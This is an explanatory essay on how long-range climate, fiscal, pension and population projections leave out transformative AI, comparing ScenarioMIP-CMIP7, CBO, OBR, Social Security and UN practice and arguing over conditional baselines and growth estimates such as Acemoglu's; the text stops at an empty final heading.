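# Long-Range Forecasts and Transformative AI: How Institutions Can Report and Plan for an Event Their Models Leave Out

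## What long-range projections are and what most of them leave out

Long-range projections describe how the climate, the economy, public finances or the population might develop over the next 30 to 80 years. Governments and international bodies publish them regularly. The US Social Security trustees estimate the program's income and costs 75 years ahead, the United Nations projects national populations to 2100, and climate researchers calculate temperatures to the end of the century and beyond. Officials use the results to set pension contributions, decide how high to build sea walls, and compare policies that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

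Many people who study artificial intelligence expect AI to be able to do nearly all human intellectual work within that same period, some of them within a few years. If they are right, the economy of 2060 may look very little like today's. Most official documents about 2060 or 2100 leave this possibility out. So do the population and income figures behind the newest climate scenarios, even though researchers updated them in 2024. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the update with the version of a decade earlier. In the middle-of-the-road case, world population peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080. In most cases, income per person in 2100 is now 10 to 25% lower than before. There may be good reasons for that revision, but it does not reflect an expectation that AI will remake the economy.

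### Forecasts, projections and what falls outside them

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability, such as "There is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow." A projection is a calculation of what would happen under certain assumptions, whether or not the person making it believes them. For example, an actuary might calculate a pension fund's balance in 2090 by assuming fixed birth rates and wage growth.

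The IPCC (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, makes the same distinction. Its glossary defines a climate prediction or forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, for example over seasons or decades. A climate projection is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions. The projection therefore depends on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized".

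A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent description of how the future may develop, usually given without a probability. One example describes a world in which countries turn inward and abandon climate policy. A baseline is the reference projection against which analysts compare policies or shocks. For example, a budget office estimates the cost of a tax cut by comparing it with a projection under current law. IPCC (2014) used "baseline" for scenarios in which governments add no climate policy beyond what is already in force, legislated or planned, and warned that these were "not intended to be predictions of the future".

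People treat long-range projections as predictions anyway. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces the habit back to the 1990s, when researchers often took a single high-emission scenario, IS92a, as their baseline despite explicit advice to use all six. Caveats tend to get lost between the people who run a model and the people who cite it. This matters for AI because a projection that leaves AI out can be correct as a conditional statement and misleads only when somebody reads it as a forecast.

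Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. For example, a single system might be able to replace a tax lawyer, a chip designer, a historian and almost anyone else who works at a desk. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on the effects, so machine labour that made the world economy double every few years would qualify however the machines worked. AGI is a likely route to transformative AI, but law, cost or slow adoption might keep it from changing much for a long time, and a collection of narrower systems might change a great deal without AGI.

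In most long-range projections, transformative AI is an unmodelled contingency, a possible event that would change the results but that the model cannot produce. For example, a pension model that extends the slow past decline in death rates cannot produce a medical breakthrough that halves them in ten years. Analysts can run the model ten thousand times, capture its rare results and draw a wide band around the central line, but the band will still leave out the breakthrough because no run can produce it.

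The IPCC also has a term for the state of knowledge that makes such events hard to handle. It speaks of deep uncertainty where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things:

- which conceptual model describes how the main driving forces relate to each other;
- which probability distributions to use for the key variables;
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

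Transformative AI seems to meet all three conditions. Researchers disagree about whether machine labour would cause explosive growth or run into bottlenecks, their estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and there is no consensus on how good a very rich world with little human work would be.

### How researchers make a climate scenario

Climate scenarios are the easiest long-range projections to examine, because the people who make them publish their methods. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the newest design in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. In CMIP, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments, and ScenarioMIP is the part that chooses the scenarios. The IPCC will use the results in its seventh assessment report.

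The work starts with a storyline. Researchers commonly use five, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs): sustainability (SSP1), middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). Each describes how the world might develop without climate change or climate policy. Demographers and economists then turn the storyline into numbers, chiefly population and income up to 2100.

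Modellers feed those numbers into an integrated assessment model, which calculates the economy, energy use, land use and emissions together. They also add climate policy, usually as a price on carbon. Many of the models then search for the cheapest mix of energy sources and land uses that meets demand under that price. For one of the new low-emission scenarios, the teams set higher carbon prices in rich regions in 2030 and let all regions converge on a single price by 2070. The model produces yearly emissions of each gas and maps of land use. The modellers adjust these to match the historical record, up to 2023 in this round, so that there is no jump between the record and the projection.

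The emissions then go into Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, the oceans, the land and, in many cases, the carbon cycle. In earlier rounds these models received a fixed concentration of carbon dioxide. Most will now receive emissions and calculate the concentration themselves, which brings in uncertainty about how much carbon forests and oceans will absorb. Other researchers combine the resulting temperatures and rainfall with population and income to estimate the damage to crops or coasts.

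AI could enter this chain in the storyline, in the income figures, or in the technology assumptions of the integrated assessment model. If all three omit it, no later step can add it. The new round allows for more uncertainty about the physics, but the range of its economic inputs has narrowed. According to Hausfather, the 2024 update lowered output in the two high-growth storylines, SSP1 and SSP5, and raised it slightly in SSP3 and SSP4.

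The chain is also slow. In the previous round, about five years passed between the integrated assessment runs and the last climate runs, so several of the "future" years had already passed when the results came out. This round has been faster. The steering group first met in June 2023, the emissions modelling began in September 2024, and the emissions data became public on 1 September 2026. But researchers will still be using income figures from 2024 for years, and AI can change a lot in that time.

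### The seven scenarios

Van Vuuren and colleagues name the scenarios after their emissions. The warming figures below are Hausfather's and come from a simple climate model. The full climate models will produce their own estimates. Each figure is the median warming in 2100 above 1850–1900 levels, with the 5–95% range in brackets. Negative emissions mean that people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

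| Scenario | Emissions path | Storyline | Net CO2 in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after a rollback of climate policy | SSP3 | 55 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then down to net zero by 2100 | SSP5 | −1 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Current policies frozen as of 2025 | SSP2 | 34 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
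| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual decline to net zero by 2100 | SSP2 | −9 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C | SSP2 | −9 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | 1.5°C by 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | SSP1 | −6 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | A larger overshoot of 1.5°C, then very large removals | SSP2 | −25 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

The range is narrower than in the previous round, mostly because the top has come down. The highest scenario in that round, SSP5-8.5, had emissions of about 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider such levels implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and recent emission trends. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers (IAMC), notes that warming could still pass 4°C by 2100, because nobody knows exactly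 how strongly the climate will respond.

### Plausible, without a probability

Every one of the seven scenarios has to be plausible, and the design depends mostly on that requirement. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario implausible when its likelihood is negligible, meaning too low to matter for the purposes of the exercise. They set no numerical threshold and acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. One test they suggest is whether some chain of causes, consistent with what scientists know about nature and society, could lead to the outcome.

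The team declines to attach probabilities to its scenarios. Other researchers have published probabilistic emissions projections, but the team thinks these rest on "subjective judgments that are not widely shared across the community". It therefore doesn't apply the IPCC's standard vocabulary for likelihood to any scenario. It says only that High and Very Low are probably less likely than the scenarios between them, because they are designed with several assumptions at the extremes. Medium is a benchmark for the effect of new policies, not the most likely scenario.

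They also acknowledge that "there might be potential futures outside the ScenarioMIP scenario range", since views about what is plausible change over time. SSP5-8.5, for example, went from official high-end scenario to implausible in about a decade. Hausfather estimates that today's policies lead to roughly 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, and that real progress on emissions probably explains only about 0.7°C of the gap. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely future, even if readers treated it as one.

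Transformative AI should probably pass the plausibility test on likelihood alone, since plenty of serious researchers give it far more than a negligible chance this century. But to pass, a future must also matter for the purposes of the exercise, which are narrow. A climate model takes emissions and land use as inputs, not the reasons behind them. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that many different societies could produce the same emissions, that their storylines are only illustrations, and that other researchers can combine the climate results with quite different economic pathways. If a world full of AI emitted about as much as the Medium scenario, the Medium climate runs would describe its climate well enough. Problems arise when someone uses the population and income figures from the same package to plan a coastline or a health service.

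### After 2100

Climate modellers will run all seven scenarios to at least 2150. Van Vuuren and colleagues also ask them to extend at least two, preferably High and Very Low, to 2500, because ice sheets and sea level respond over centuries.

The integrated assessment models stop at 2100 because, the team explains, uncertainty about society and the economy limits their usefulness beyond that date. After 2100, emissions follow simple rules instead. In the High extension, emissions stay slightly above their 2100 level until 2180 and then fall to zero, and warming settles at around 6°C. In the Low-to-Negative extension, people remove about 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for a century, more than half of what the world emits today, until temperatures are close to pre-industrial levels. The team checks these curves only against physical limits, using estimates of fossil fuel reserves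 and safe underground storage, and finds that some of them may exceed those limits. It does not consider the economy that would pay for a century of carbon removal.

This is a sensible way to study ice sheets. It also means that the modellers already accept that they don't trust their picture of society after 2100. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2050 would set that cutoff half a century earlier.

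### Where AI appears in the design

Van Vuuren and colleagues mention AI once in the paper's scientific discussion, as a tool. They expect machine learning will soon allow emulators, fast programs that imitate full climate models, to take over some of the computing. They never mention AI as a driver of population, income, energy use or emissions. They also don't mention the electricity demand of data centres, even in the High scenario, which assumes energy-intensive technology.

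The modellers do declare other omissions. The largest is the damage that warming would do to harvests, economies or ecosystems, which none of the seven scenarios includes. They give two reasons. Impact researchers will use the scenarios to calculate that damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Integrated assessment models also cover only some of the impacts, so including them would give a partial and rather arbitrary result. The modellers acknowledge that the scenarios are therefore plausible only on the assumption of no climate impacts, and that this matters most for the high scenarios. They do include volcanic dust, but because nobody can predict eruptions, they set its future level at the 1850–2021 average.

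The scenarios assume that transformative AI will be absent, but this assumption is never stated. They also don't include an average effect for AI, because there is no history of comparable events to average. Some researchers have proposed adding AI to the SSPs. *Scenarios* collects criticisms of integrated assessment models, including that they also hardly consider a world where the economy stops growing.

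### Why AGI is missing: the explanations on offer

People who expect AGI soon have puzzled over why it hardly comes up in economics classes, political research or UN goals for 2050. Between them and their critics they have produced quite a list of explanations:

- Specialists in economics and politics do not follow AI closely. A good argument would reach them in the end, but that takes time when few people work in both fields.
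- AGI was long a minority concern even among computer scientists, so outsiders had little reason to take it up.
- People in AI overrate the importance of their own field, and everyone else has it about right.
- The world at large, very clever people included, is bad at dealing with things that are strange and new.
- Economists prize measured causal effects, and nobody can measure the effect of something that has not happened. Their journals may also favour established topics.
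- No body comparable to the IPCC produces or checks forecasts of AI, so an official forecaster has nothing authoritative to cite.
- If AGI matters a great deal, then the expertise of lawyers, journalists and politicians matters less, which gives them a motive to look away.
- AGI does not exist yet, and planners don't build their budgets around fusion power either.
- The discussion is going on, and the people who miss it have looked in the wrong places.

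Forecasters may also leave AGI out on purpose. If AGI arrived soon and changed everything within a few years, any plan made today might be useless, so it would make sense to plan for the world in which it comes late. But forecasters who reasoned this way would presumably say so occasionally, at least in a side note, as the ScenarioMIP team does with climate damage.

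## The view that projections should leave it out and state the condition

An institution can deliberately leave transformative AI out of its projections and tell readers so. For example, a pension report might begin, "These figures assume that AI does not transform the economy before 2100." The actuaries would then calculate the figures as usual. The result is a conditional projection, or a conditional baseline if analysts use it to compare policies.

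### The case for a conditional projection

Most official projections are made to inform policy. Congress requires Social Security's trustees to report how far the program's revenue would fall short under current law. The Social Security Administration (2026) explains that this shortfall indicates how large a change in the law the program will need. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, likewise calculates its baseline as if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same (CBO, 2026).

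A British case shows how this isolates the effect of a policy. Under the "triple lock", UK governments raise the state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. The 50-year baseline in the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) keeps the triple lock, and state pension spending rises from 5% of GDP to around 9%. If the pension instead rises in line with earnings, spending reaches around 7%. Both projections assume the same population and economic growth, so the difference of about 2% of GDP comes from the triple lock alone.

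The OBR could also put an economy transformed by AI into both runs, and the comparison would still isolate the policy's effect. But readers would have to accept that economy first, and there is no agreed version of it. A minister who disliked the result could dispute the AI assumptions instead of discussing pensions.

Stating the same condition every year also makes reports comparable from one year to the next. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a US budget think tank, breaks down the latest deterioration in Social Security's finances by cause in its *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). Lower birth rates account for 0.35% of taxable payroll, fewer temporary or unlawfully present immigrants for 0.21%, and the 2025 tax and spending law for 0.16%. Yearly changes in an AI forecast could easily outweigh effects of this size. Users of the prediction market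 Manifold cut their estimate of the chance of an AI-driven break in US growth, unemployment or productivity trends from 52% to 25% between January and late April 2025, according to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025). A pension report tied to that estimate would have changed sharply within four months for reasons unrelated to pensions.

Another argument is that actuaries know about death rates and wages but have no special knowledge of machine learning. In *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), Social Security's actuaries call the future pace of innovation and its effects on productivity "extremely difficult to foresee". If they guessed anyway, their guess would have official authority without the expertise to justify it, and a government might start spending the expected proceeds of a boom that never came.

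Official projections also leave out nuclear war and great pandemics. The OBR's baseline assumes "stable, positive economic growth throughout the 50-year period", which rules out both. Few people think the OBR should model British tax receipts after a nuclear exchange, and someone could reasonably ask why it should treat AI differently.

### How to state an assumption known to be false

Climate modellers offer the best example of how to word the condition. Van Vuuren and colleagues state in the main text that their scenarios leave out climate damage. They call this assumption hypothetical, describe the scenarios as plausible "conditional on the assumption of no climate change impacts", and tell readers where the assumption matters most.

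A pension report could do the same in a few sentences: "We assume that AI raises productivity no faster than computers did. Many researchers expect faster growth. The assumption matters most after 2040, especially for payroll tax revenue." The actuaries could add this with little effort and without forecasting AI.

The comparison with climate scenarios is limited, because those scenarios go to a large community of impact researchers who add the damage the scenarios leave out. Pension and budget projections have no established second stage in which somebody does this for AI, so the numbers that reach decision-makers tend to still leave it out.

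### What official bodies do

Current practice is somewhere between stating a condition and making a forecast. The table compares CBO, the OBR, the Social Security trustees (*2026 OASDI Trustees Report*), and the United Nations (*World Population Prospects 2024*). Productivity here means output per hour worked.

| Body | Projects to | Central assumption | AI in the central projection |
|---|---|---|---|
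| CBO | 2056 | Productivity growth of 1.32% a year in 2035–55 (March 2025 outlook) | A boost of 0.1 percentage points |
| Social Security trustees | 2100 | Productivity growth of 1.63% a year; 1.75 children per woman | Nothing on top of the historical average |
| OBR | 2075–76 | Productivity growth of 1.4% a year | A "growing effect" of unstated size |
| United Nations | 2100 | Long-run average of 1.62 children per woman in countries where fertility has already passed its low point | Only through past births |

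CBO's baseline is conditional on current law, but it rests on an economic forecast in which productivity grows faster "as generative artificial intelligence (AI) is more widely adopted". AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the boost at 0.1 percentage points a year. That makes the economy about 1% larger after a decade, so the boost is easy to miss in the overall forecast. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026), CBO expects the economy to grow 2.2% after inflation in 2026 and 1.8% a year after that.

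The Social Security actuaries start from history. US productivity grew by 1.60% a year between 1969 and 2019. For the future, the Social Security Administration assumes 2% a year in private business and farming, which together make up 76% of the economy. It assumes zero in government and nonprofit organisations, because statisticians measure the output of those sectors by what goes into them, chiefly hours of work. A tax office that handled twice as many returns with the same staff would show no gain. The remaining 7% is mostly the rental value of homes that people own and live in, and the actuaries let it grow at the same rate as the whole economy. If g is that rate, then

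g = 0.76 × 2.00 + 0.07 × g,

which gives 1.63%. The trustees also publish results for 1.93% and 1.33%.

The actuaries describe a dispute among economists about AI. Robert Gordon argues that inventions as powerful as electricity and the combustion engine are unlikely to come again soon. Erik Brynjolfsson expects AI to revive growth after a slow period in which firms invest and reorganise. The actuaries see an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, but none on how large its effect will be or how long it will last. They conclude that any boost would help lift growth from its recent slow pace, 1.20% a year between 2007 and 2019, to the 1.63% average they already assume. AI is therefore one of their reasons for that assumption, and they add nothing more for it. The trustees used the same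 1.63% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

The OBR's baseline includes a small effect from AI but doesn't quantify it. The OBR assumes that total factor productivity growth, the part of productivity growth that doesn't come from giving each worker more equipment, rises from 0.8% to 1% a year over a decade. It attributes this to the fading impact of Brexit and "a growing effect from AI", so AI can account for at most 0.2 points of the increase. It also cites outside estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth, which range from under 0.2 to 0.8 points a year.

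The OBR bases its side scenarios on past eras rather than on those estimates. In the higher-productivity scenario, productivity growth returns to its pace in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, which adds about 0.4 percentage points a year and leaves GDP in 2075–76 almost 17% above the baseline. Someone born in 1991 would see nearly as much growth over a lifetime as someone born in 1961. The highest AI estimate the OBR cites is about twice the increase in this scenario, but still far below what transformative AI would mean.

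UN demographers need no productivity assumption. For each country, they estimate how quickly fertility falls as families get smaller, filling gaps with other countries' experience. They then draw 2,000 possible paths to 2100 and use the average as their main projection. AI can affect these fertility paths only through births that have already happened. The United Nations acknowledges "an implicit assumption that the conditions facilitating fertility decline will persist", which is probably the closest any of the four bodies comes to a condition like ScenarioMIP's. Its alternative projections vary births, deaths and migration, including one that moves fertility to replacement level immediately.

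Private forecasters do much the same. AEI pointed out in 2025 that most of the optimistic growth forecasts from banks and consultants treated AI as a technology like the steam engine or the internet, and did not assume AGI.

Including a small AI effect makes a conditional baseline much less useful. A researcher adding a faster AI scenario to CBO's numbers has to remove the tenth of a point already included for AI, or count it twice. The effect can't be removed from the OBR's numbers because the OBR doesn't give its size. ScenarioMIP left out climate damage altogether, partly to avoid this problem. A clean conditional baseline would either exclude any further effect from AI or state its size.

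These institutions are also already guessing about technology. CBO's 1.32% is almost the same as the trustees' pessimistic case, while the White House budget office expected 2.41% for 2035, well above the trustees' optimistic case. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls the trustees' productivity and mortality assumptions unpersuasive. It therefore seems odd to treat a plain statement about AI as outside the institutions' competence.

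### Whether readers see the condition

A condition helps only if people read it. The OBR does better than most at this, warning readers in the second paragraph of its executive summary not to see its scenarios as forecasts. Josephs and Miles (2026) repeated the warning, "Not forecasts", in their slides presenting the results, *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*. But the OBR's main reasons for the warning are that all its assumptions are uncertain and that a future government would have to act before debt grew without limit. Readers who take the warning seriously still don't learn that the figures assume a modest effect from AI.

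American officials use the language of forecasting. The Social Security trustees call their central economic assumptions "best estimates", including in *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), their summary for the public. The actuaries explain their reasoning about AI in a separate technical memorandum, while the main text on productivity in the Trustees Report gives the three growth rates without mentioning AI.

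The UN's implicit assumption appears on page 32 of a methodology report. But in a note to a chart of world population, the UN gives a 95% probability that the future trend will lie within the range shown, without stating a condition. When it published the projections, it announced that "it is expected that the world's population will peak in the mid-2080s" (United Nations, 2024).

Public reports of these figures often drop even the word "expected". Dawn reported in *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024) that "Earth's population will peak in the mid-2080s". In *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget wrote that the national debt "will rise to 175%" of GDP by 2056. The Committee's staff surely know what a CBO baseline is, and they switch to "would" in the next sentence, so they probably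 wrote "will" because it is easier, not out of ignorance.

Some users do treat the official projection as a baseline for comparison. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* starts from CBO's path to 175% and models how four AI scenarios would change the federal budget over ten years. Advocates of conditional projections hope for this division of work, in which the official body supplies a fixed reference and specialists work out the departures from it.

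Institutions could make the condition harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the headline number. CBO could write, for example, "Debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056 if laws stay as they are and AI has only a small effect on growth." Journalists could still cut the condition, but they would have to do it deliberately.

### How a condition wears out

Suppose that each year, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, there is a 3% chance that it will. The 3% is only an illustration, since estimates of when even AGI will arrive differ by decades. The condition then has a 97% chance of holding through any one year, so the probability that it still holds after n years is 0.97ⁿ. The table shows this probability for three different yearly chances. The last column is for a projection made in 2026 that runs to 2100.

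| Yearly chance of the event | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 48% |
| 3% | 74% | 47% | 22% | 10% |

If the condition has a 3% chance of failing each year, it will probably hold through CBO's ten-year budget projections. After 23 years, which is within CBO's 30-year outlook, it is more likely to have failed than to hold. The probability that it still holds falls to 22% by the end of the OBR's 50-year projections and to 10% by 2100, when the Social Security and UN projections end. A 25-year-old American who starts work today will reach the full retirement age of 67 in 42 years, and the trustees' figures would have a 28% chance of still applying then.

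The conditional statement itself stays true throughout, but it becomes a poor basis for any decision that depends on what will actually happen.

The yearly chance need not stay constant. If it were 3% for 20 years and then dropped to zero, perhaps because AI had hit a permanent obstacle, the probability that the condition holds would stay at 54% from then on. The last decades of each edition are always the least reliable, but each new edition starts again from the present, so an annual report doesn't become less reliable over time, provided the event has not happened and its yearly chance has not risen.

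The event would also change some results more than others. Everyone who will be over 50 in 2075 has already been born, so a sudden change in birth rates could not affect their number, though a change in death rates could. GDP and tax receipts might be completely different within a few years.

### Whether AI is like a war or a pandemic

Projections also omit other events that are at least as probable as transformative AI. Based on recent history, the OBR assumes that a major economic shock occurs about once every nine years. If the chance were one in nine every year, the probability of 50 years without a shock would be about 0.3%, so the baseline's condition of steady growth is almost certain to fail. But the OBR knows roughly what such shocks cost and can add them in a separate scenario. With a shock every nine years, debt in 2075–76 is higher by about 50% of GDP than in the same scenario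 without shocks.

Nuclear war is a better comparison, but it does not clearly favour leaving AI out. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.1% a year, there would be a 93% chance of avoiding one through 2100, and leaving it out of projections would be easy to defend. At 1% a year, that chance would be 48%. Ignoring nuclear war might then be a mistake itself, and so a poor precedent for leaving out AI.

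A larger difference is how long the effects last. In the second quarter of 2020, Covid-19 pushed US GDP more than 9% below its previous peak, but GDP passed that peak again in early 2021. Productivity jumped in 2020, fell in 2022 and was growing at a normal pace by 2023. The Social Security Administration reasons that a shock matters for a 75-year assumption only if it changes productivity's growth rate, not just its level. Its actuaries find no firm basis for thinking that the pandemic changed the growth rate, so they leave it out. By the same test, they would have to include transformative AI if they expected it, because its main effect would be a lasting change in growth.

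Long historical averages also include the effects of past recessions and epidemics, so a projection based on them allows for such events to some extent, but they include nothing like transformative AI. The Social Security actuaries use no data from before 1959, because older figures are less reliable. The OBR looks back much further and finds that British output per hour shrank by almost 0.25% a year between 1761 and 1800. An official in 1800 who extended that average forward would have projected a slow decline in productivity, just before two centuries of growth. But electricity, cars and computers have all arrived since then, and average growth did not exceed about 3.75% a year in any era. Someone who expects AI to be a similar technology has good reason to trust the averages.

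AI also differs from wars, recessions and pandemics because it could either improve or damage public finances. Those other events usually damage them, so people who know that a projection leaves them out can assume that the true outlook is somewhat worse. They can't assume this about AI. In the OBR's higher-productivity scenario, debt in 2075–76 is lower than in the baseline by about 120% of GDP. Almost all of that gain disappears if governments let spending grow along with GDP, as they broadly have for the past 50 years. The OBR adds that AI could move income from wages to profits, which the UK taxes less. In slides on its economic outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) names faster productivity growth as one reason why interest rates will stay above their average of the past decade, and higher rates make debt more expensive. The Brookings paper finds that GDP growth has by far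 the largest effect on deficits, but its model also includes longer lives, changes in how many people work and higher defence spending.

Social Security is especially exposed because it depends mainly on a tax on earnings. The Social Security trustees assume that the share of GDP going to workers will recover from 58.0% in 2025 to 61.2% by 2035 and stay there until 2100. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, GDP could rise sharply while the earnings taxed to fund pensions shrank.

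## The view that existing ranges are already wide enough

Official projections usually include high and low variants, and some people think these already cover AI. On this view, if AI spreads through the economy as electricity and computing did, growth will fall between the variants, and forecasters don't need to add a special warning or scenario. The Social Security trustees' optimistic variant adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the OBR's higher-productivity scenario adds about 0.4.

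The view depends on three premises: growth in rich countries has been steady through earlier inventions, people and firms adopt new technology slowly, and tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest of the economy. Good evidence supports all three, but it is less clear that they will hold until 2100.

### Steady growth through earlier inventions

Davidson (2021), who takes explosive growth seriously, acknowledges in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, through all the inventions of that time.

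Growth varies more over shorter periods. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year since. If those figures cover private business only, as such figures often do, a return to 2.3% would mean about 1.9% for the whole economy under the trustees' formula. That is just below their optimistic variant of 1.93%, so the range covers a return to the postwar growth rate, but not much more.

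The economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson calculated formal ranges from the record by fitting a statistical model to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and projecting it a century ahead. Their ranges are very wide because small differences in annual growth compound. An economy that grows 1% a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, and one that grows 3% a year is 19 times as large. But a model fitted to those years can only produce the kind of growth that occurred in them.

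### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for slow adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have very large effects, as electricity did, but over decades. They separate inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing useful products and from people and firms adopting those products. Each step has its own speed limit. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds a last step, in which organisations, laws and habits adapt. Benchmark scores measure progress only on the first step, and economic statistics measure it only on the last.

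Factories are the standard example, and Rinehart (2026) described their history in testimony to the US Senate. Before electricity, owners arranged their factories around a large central engine that drove all the machines through belts. Electric power allowed a different kind of factory, but only if owners were willing to redesign, and the change sped up only after 1914–17.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate how fast AI is spreading because they confuse access with use. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of US adults use generative AI, but people use it in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose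 from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

These figures are now old. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, uses newer data, mostly up to June 2026. It finds that adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

Jobs have also turned out to be harder to automate than the tasks in them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reported that the clinic has 55% more radiologists than it did when Hinton made his prediction. Hinton has since withdrawn it. Narayanan sees no particular skill that explains why radiologists are still in demand, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of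 tasks.

Software is a more recent case. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects that people elsewhere will also hand over any task they can specify, and that the hard-to-describe work between those tasks will remain a human bottleneck.

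All this is good evidence about the next ten years, but much weaker evidence about 2075 or 2100. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote given in July, describes AI as a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, that is, as transformative AI. If that transformation takes 40 years, a pension projection to 2100 still has to cover it and the decades after it.

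Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and decline to look beyond a certain point. They say that trying to predict electricity at the start of the industrial revolution would have been futile. They think that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". High and low variants are little help with wholesale errors, though they deal well with slight ones.

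The most likely source of such an error is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats this as the central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, and a more capable AI system would not change that by improving its own design. But they acknowledge that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, and Narayanan said in 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

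### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a much-cited estimate of AI's effect on productivity. It relies on Hulten's theorem. By this theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the percentage saved multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If accounting made up 2% of the economy and AI cut its cost by 10%, total productivity would rise by 0.2%.

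Acemoglu applied this to all tasks together:

productivity gain = tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

AI affects 4.6% of all tasks within ten years (0.20 × 0.23) and cuts their labour cost by 27%. The last factor accounts for wages being only part of a task's cost. Total factor productivity then rises by 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the figure to 0.53% because the early experiments had tested AI on easy tasks, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and are harder to learn.

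Other economists kept the method and changed the numbers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares the inputs and results of 14 forecasts, including Acemoglu's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on each factor differently and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. The OECD added the benefit to industries that buy cheaper inputs from others, subtracted an amount because the industries that AI improves least take up a growing share of the economy, and got 0.25–0.6 points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, continued the calculation to 2075 and found a total gain of 3.7%. That would fit easily within the OBR's range, since the OBR's higher-productivity scenario ends almost 17% above the baseline.

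The formula works for small changes to an existing economy. It counts the savings from doing the same tasks more cheaply, but not the gains from new products or faster research. The Penn Wharton group warns readers that new products are left out. When International Monetary Fund economists applied Acemoglu's method to Europe, they stopped their projection at five years because the method doesn't capture long-term transformation, which a 75-year projection needs to include.

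### What the forecasts assume about AI

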